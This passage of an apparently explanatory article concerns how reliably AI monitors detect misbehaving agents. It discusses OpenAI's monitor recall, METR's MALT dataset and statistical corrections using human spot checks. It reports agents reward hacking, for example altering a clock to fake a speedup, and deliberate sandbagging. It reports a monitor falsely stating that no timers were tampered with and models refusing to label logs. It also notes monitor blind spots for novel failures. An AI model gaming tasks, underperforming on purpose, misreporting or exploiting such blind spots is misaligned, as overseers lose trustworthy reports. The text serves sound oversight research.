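The sample is also small. It has only 21 failures, and running the monitor ten times on each transcript does not add more. Even if the 21 were a random sample of severe failures and the monitor had caught every one, the auditors could be 95% confident only that its recall was above 87%.

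OpenAI reports a weaker result for 63 transcripts that it labelled as borderline severity 3. The monitor gave them a score of 3 or higher 69% of the time, and 2 or higher 98.2% of the time. Many borderline cases would therefore score just below the level that people mainly review.

A more informative experiment tested whether the monitor could catch kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. For each labelled transcript, OpenAI removed all or nearly all of the description of the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. It found that 95% of severity 3 transcripts would still score at least 2, but fewer than half would score 3. Most of the severe failures of a new kind could therefore have gone unread under the review process at the time. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to pick out unusual transcripts with scores of 1 or 2.

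The monitor in this experiment can't rely on a description written after people had found the failure, which removes one reason its recall might be overestimated. But the experiment can only imitate new kinds of failure with kinds that OpenAI already knows. If people have missed the unknown kinds because they are harder to notice, the monitor's recall on them would be even lower.

### METR's dataset of misbehaving agents

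METR's *MALT* (2025) is a dataset of 10,919 transcripts for testing monitors. The transcripts show AI agents working on software and research tasks. Some agents cheated at their task, which METR calls reward hacking, and others deliberately underperformed, which it calls sandbagging.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour or related behaviour, unprompted | 171 |
| Sandbagging or similar behaviour that METR had prompted | 1,505 |
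| Benign, checked by people | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not checked | 8,229 |

METR found the unprompted cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having AI models classify some transcripts. It warns that the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful estimate of how often agents misbehave, because of how it selected the transcripts. The dataset may also contain more misbehaviour than its labels show, since METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign transcripts to be mislabelled. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, almost three times the number of unprompted cases it identified.

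Selection probably affects the measured recall as well. Failures that a keyword search or an AI classifier can find are likely to be easier for an AI monitor to catch too. Cases that METR found through unusual scores are a fairer test, because a suspiciously good score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. METR's monitors missed some obvious cases that METR had found by other methods. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead altered the clock so that the elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. The monitor scored this transcript 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

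METR made the sandbagging cases by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then having another model remove those instructions from Claude's reasoning. Many of the resulting cases are obvious, and METR thinks real sandbagging could be subtler or leave no sign in the transcript.

In METR's original test, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson thought a different prompt might have got these models to label them, but kept METR's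 prompt to keep the results comparable.

They conclude that AI auditors can't be relied on to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion holds only if the behaviour is fairly common or the judge has far fewer false alarms. A judge with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% would measure a true rate of 20% as 23%, which auditors could easily correct. It would measure the company's true rate of 0.1% as 5.1%, and auditors would have to correct that by subtracting a false alarm rate 50 times as large as the true rate. Even if they estimated the false alarm rate from 10,000 transcripts checked to be good, the standard error would be over twice the true rate.

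A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but MALT is too small to test a very strict one. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the 1,014 checked benign transcripts would contain about one false alarm.

### Judging everything and checking at random

Prediction-powered inference uses human checks to correct an AI judge's average error:

estimate = average AI verdict over all transcripts + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) over the random subset

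Each verdict is 1 for bad and 0 for good, so a miss by the AI raises the second average and a false alarm lowers it. If people checked every transcript and made no mistakes, the two averages would add up to exactly the true rate. Checking a random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the second average, whatever kinds of mistake the AI makes. The auditors don't need to know r or f, or to assume that all transcripts are equally difficult for the AI.

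In the company's log, the AI judge's average is 0.19%. If people check 10,000 random transcripts, they should find about ten false alarms and one miss. The average difference between their labels and the judge's is (1 − 10)/10,000, or −0.09 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 0.10%.

The subset of transcripts that people check has to be random. If they check only transcripts that the AI marked as bad, they will find its false alarms but never the bad transcripts it missed, so the correction can only lower the estimate. Even if the auditors weight those checks properly, the estimate will converge to 0.09%.

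How much the AI judge helps depends on how many mistakes it makes relative to the number of failures. The judge in the example misjudges about 0.11% of transcripts, slightly more than the 0.1% that are bad. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.032 if the auditors used only the 10,000 human verdicts. For a behaviour with a true rate of 20%, a judge that was wrong 5% of the time could reduce the number of human checks needed by about two thirds.

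The auditors can lower the standard error by giving some transcripts a higher chance of being checked than others and weighting each difference by the inverse of that chance. Suppose people read all 1,899 marked transcripts and a random 8,101 of the unmarked ones. This removes every false alarm, and the standard error falls to 0.011 points. There is a 44% chance that the unmarked sample contains no misses, in which case the range would be 0.09% to about 0.13%.

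More AI verdicts cannot replace human checks. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows that if the number of human checks stays fixed, labeling more records with AI eventually stops making the estimate more precise.

### When most of the bias comes from misses

Farahat's study also includes a case in which misses caused most of the harm. A small language model labelled which of 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts were for remote jobs. Farahat wanted to know how much more those jobs paid, so the main result is about bias in a pay comparison rather than a rate.

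Employers had recorded 13.4% of the jobs as remote, but the model labelled only 6.9% as remote. It missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. Checking only the flagged adverts would not have revealed this, because about 95% of them were remote according to their text. The model tended to catch short adverts that announced remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long adverts were for better-paid jobs, so remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs when the corrected figure was about 15%.

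Farahat drew a pilot sample of 350 adverts from the flagged and unflagged groups and compared the model's labels with careful readings of the text. The sample contained 62 misses and eight false alarms. Farahat estimated that misses caused 91% of the bias, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. Under the method, further checks should have gone to unflagged adverts, but Farahat's second round covered both groups, partly because Farahat also tested an improved label that used the job's location. For that label, misses caused only about half the bias.

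Pinterest's advice to concentrate on false alarms and Farahat's advice to look for misses are each right for their own case. Whether a simple rate comes out too high or too low depends on which error is more common. The company's AI judge produces 999 false alarms and 100 misses, so its measured rate is too high. The job model produced about 300 apparent false alarms and 2,637 misses, so its rate was too low. An auditor can tell which case applies only by checking some flagged and some unflagged transcripts.

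The reference labels can also be wrong. When Farahat read the job adverts that the model had apparently flagged as remote by mistake, 86% were remote according to their text, but the employer had not ticked the box. Other information can also influence readers. A reader who could see the salary seemed more inclined to classify well-paid jobs as remote, although the evidence was not conclusive, so Farahat hid the salary and the model's label from the readers. People who check an AI judge's verdicts on transcripts should likewise make their own decision before they see the AI's.
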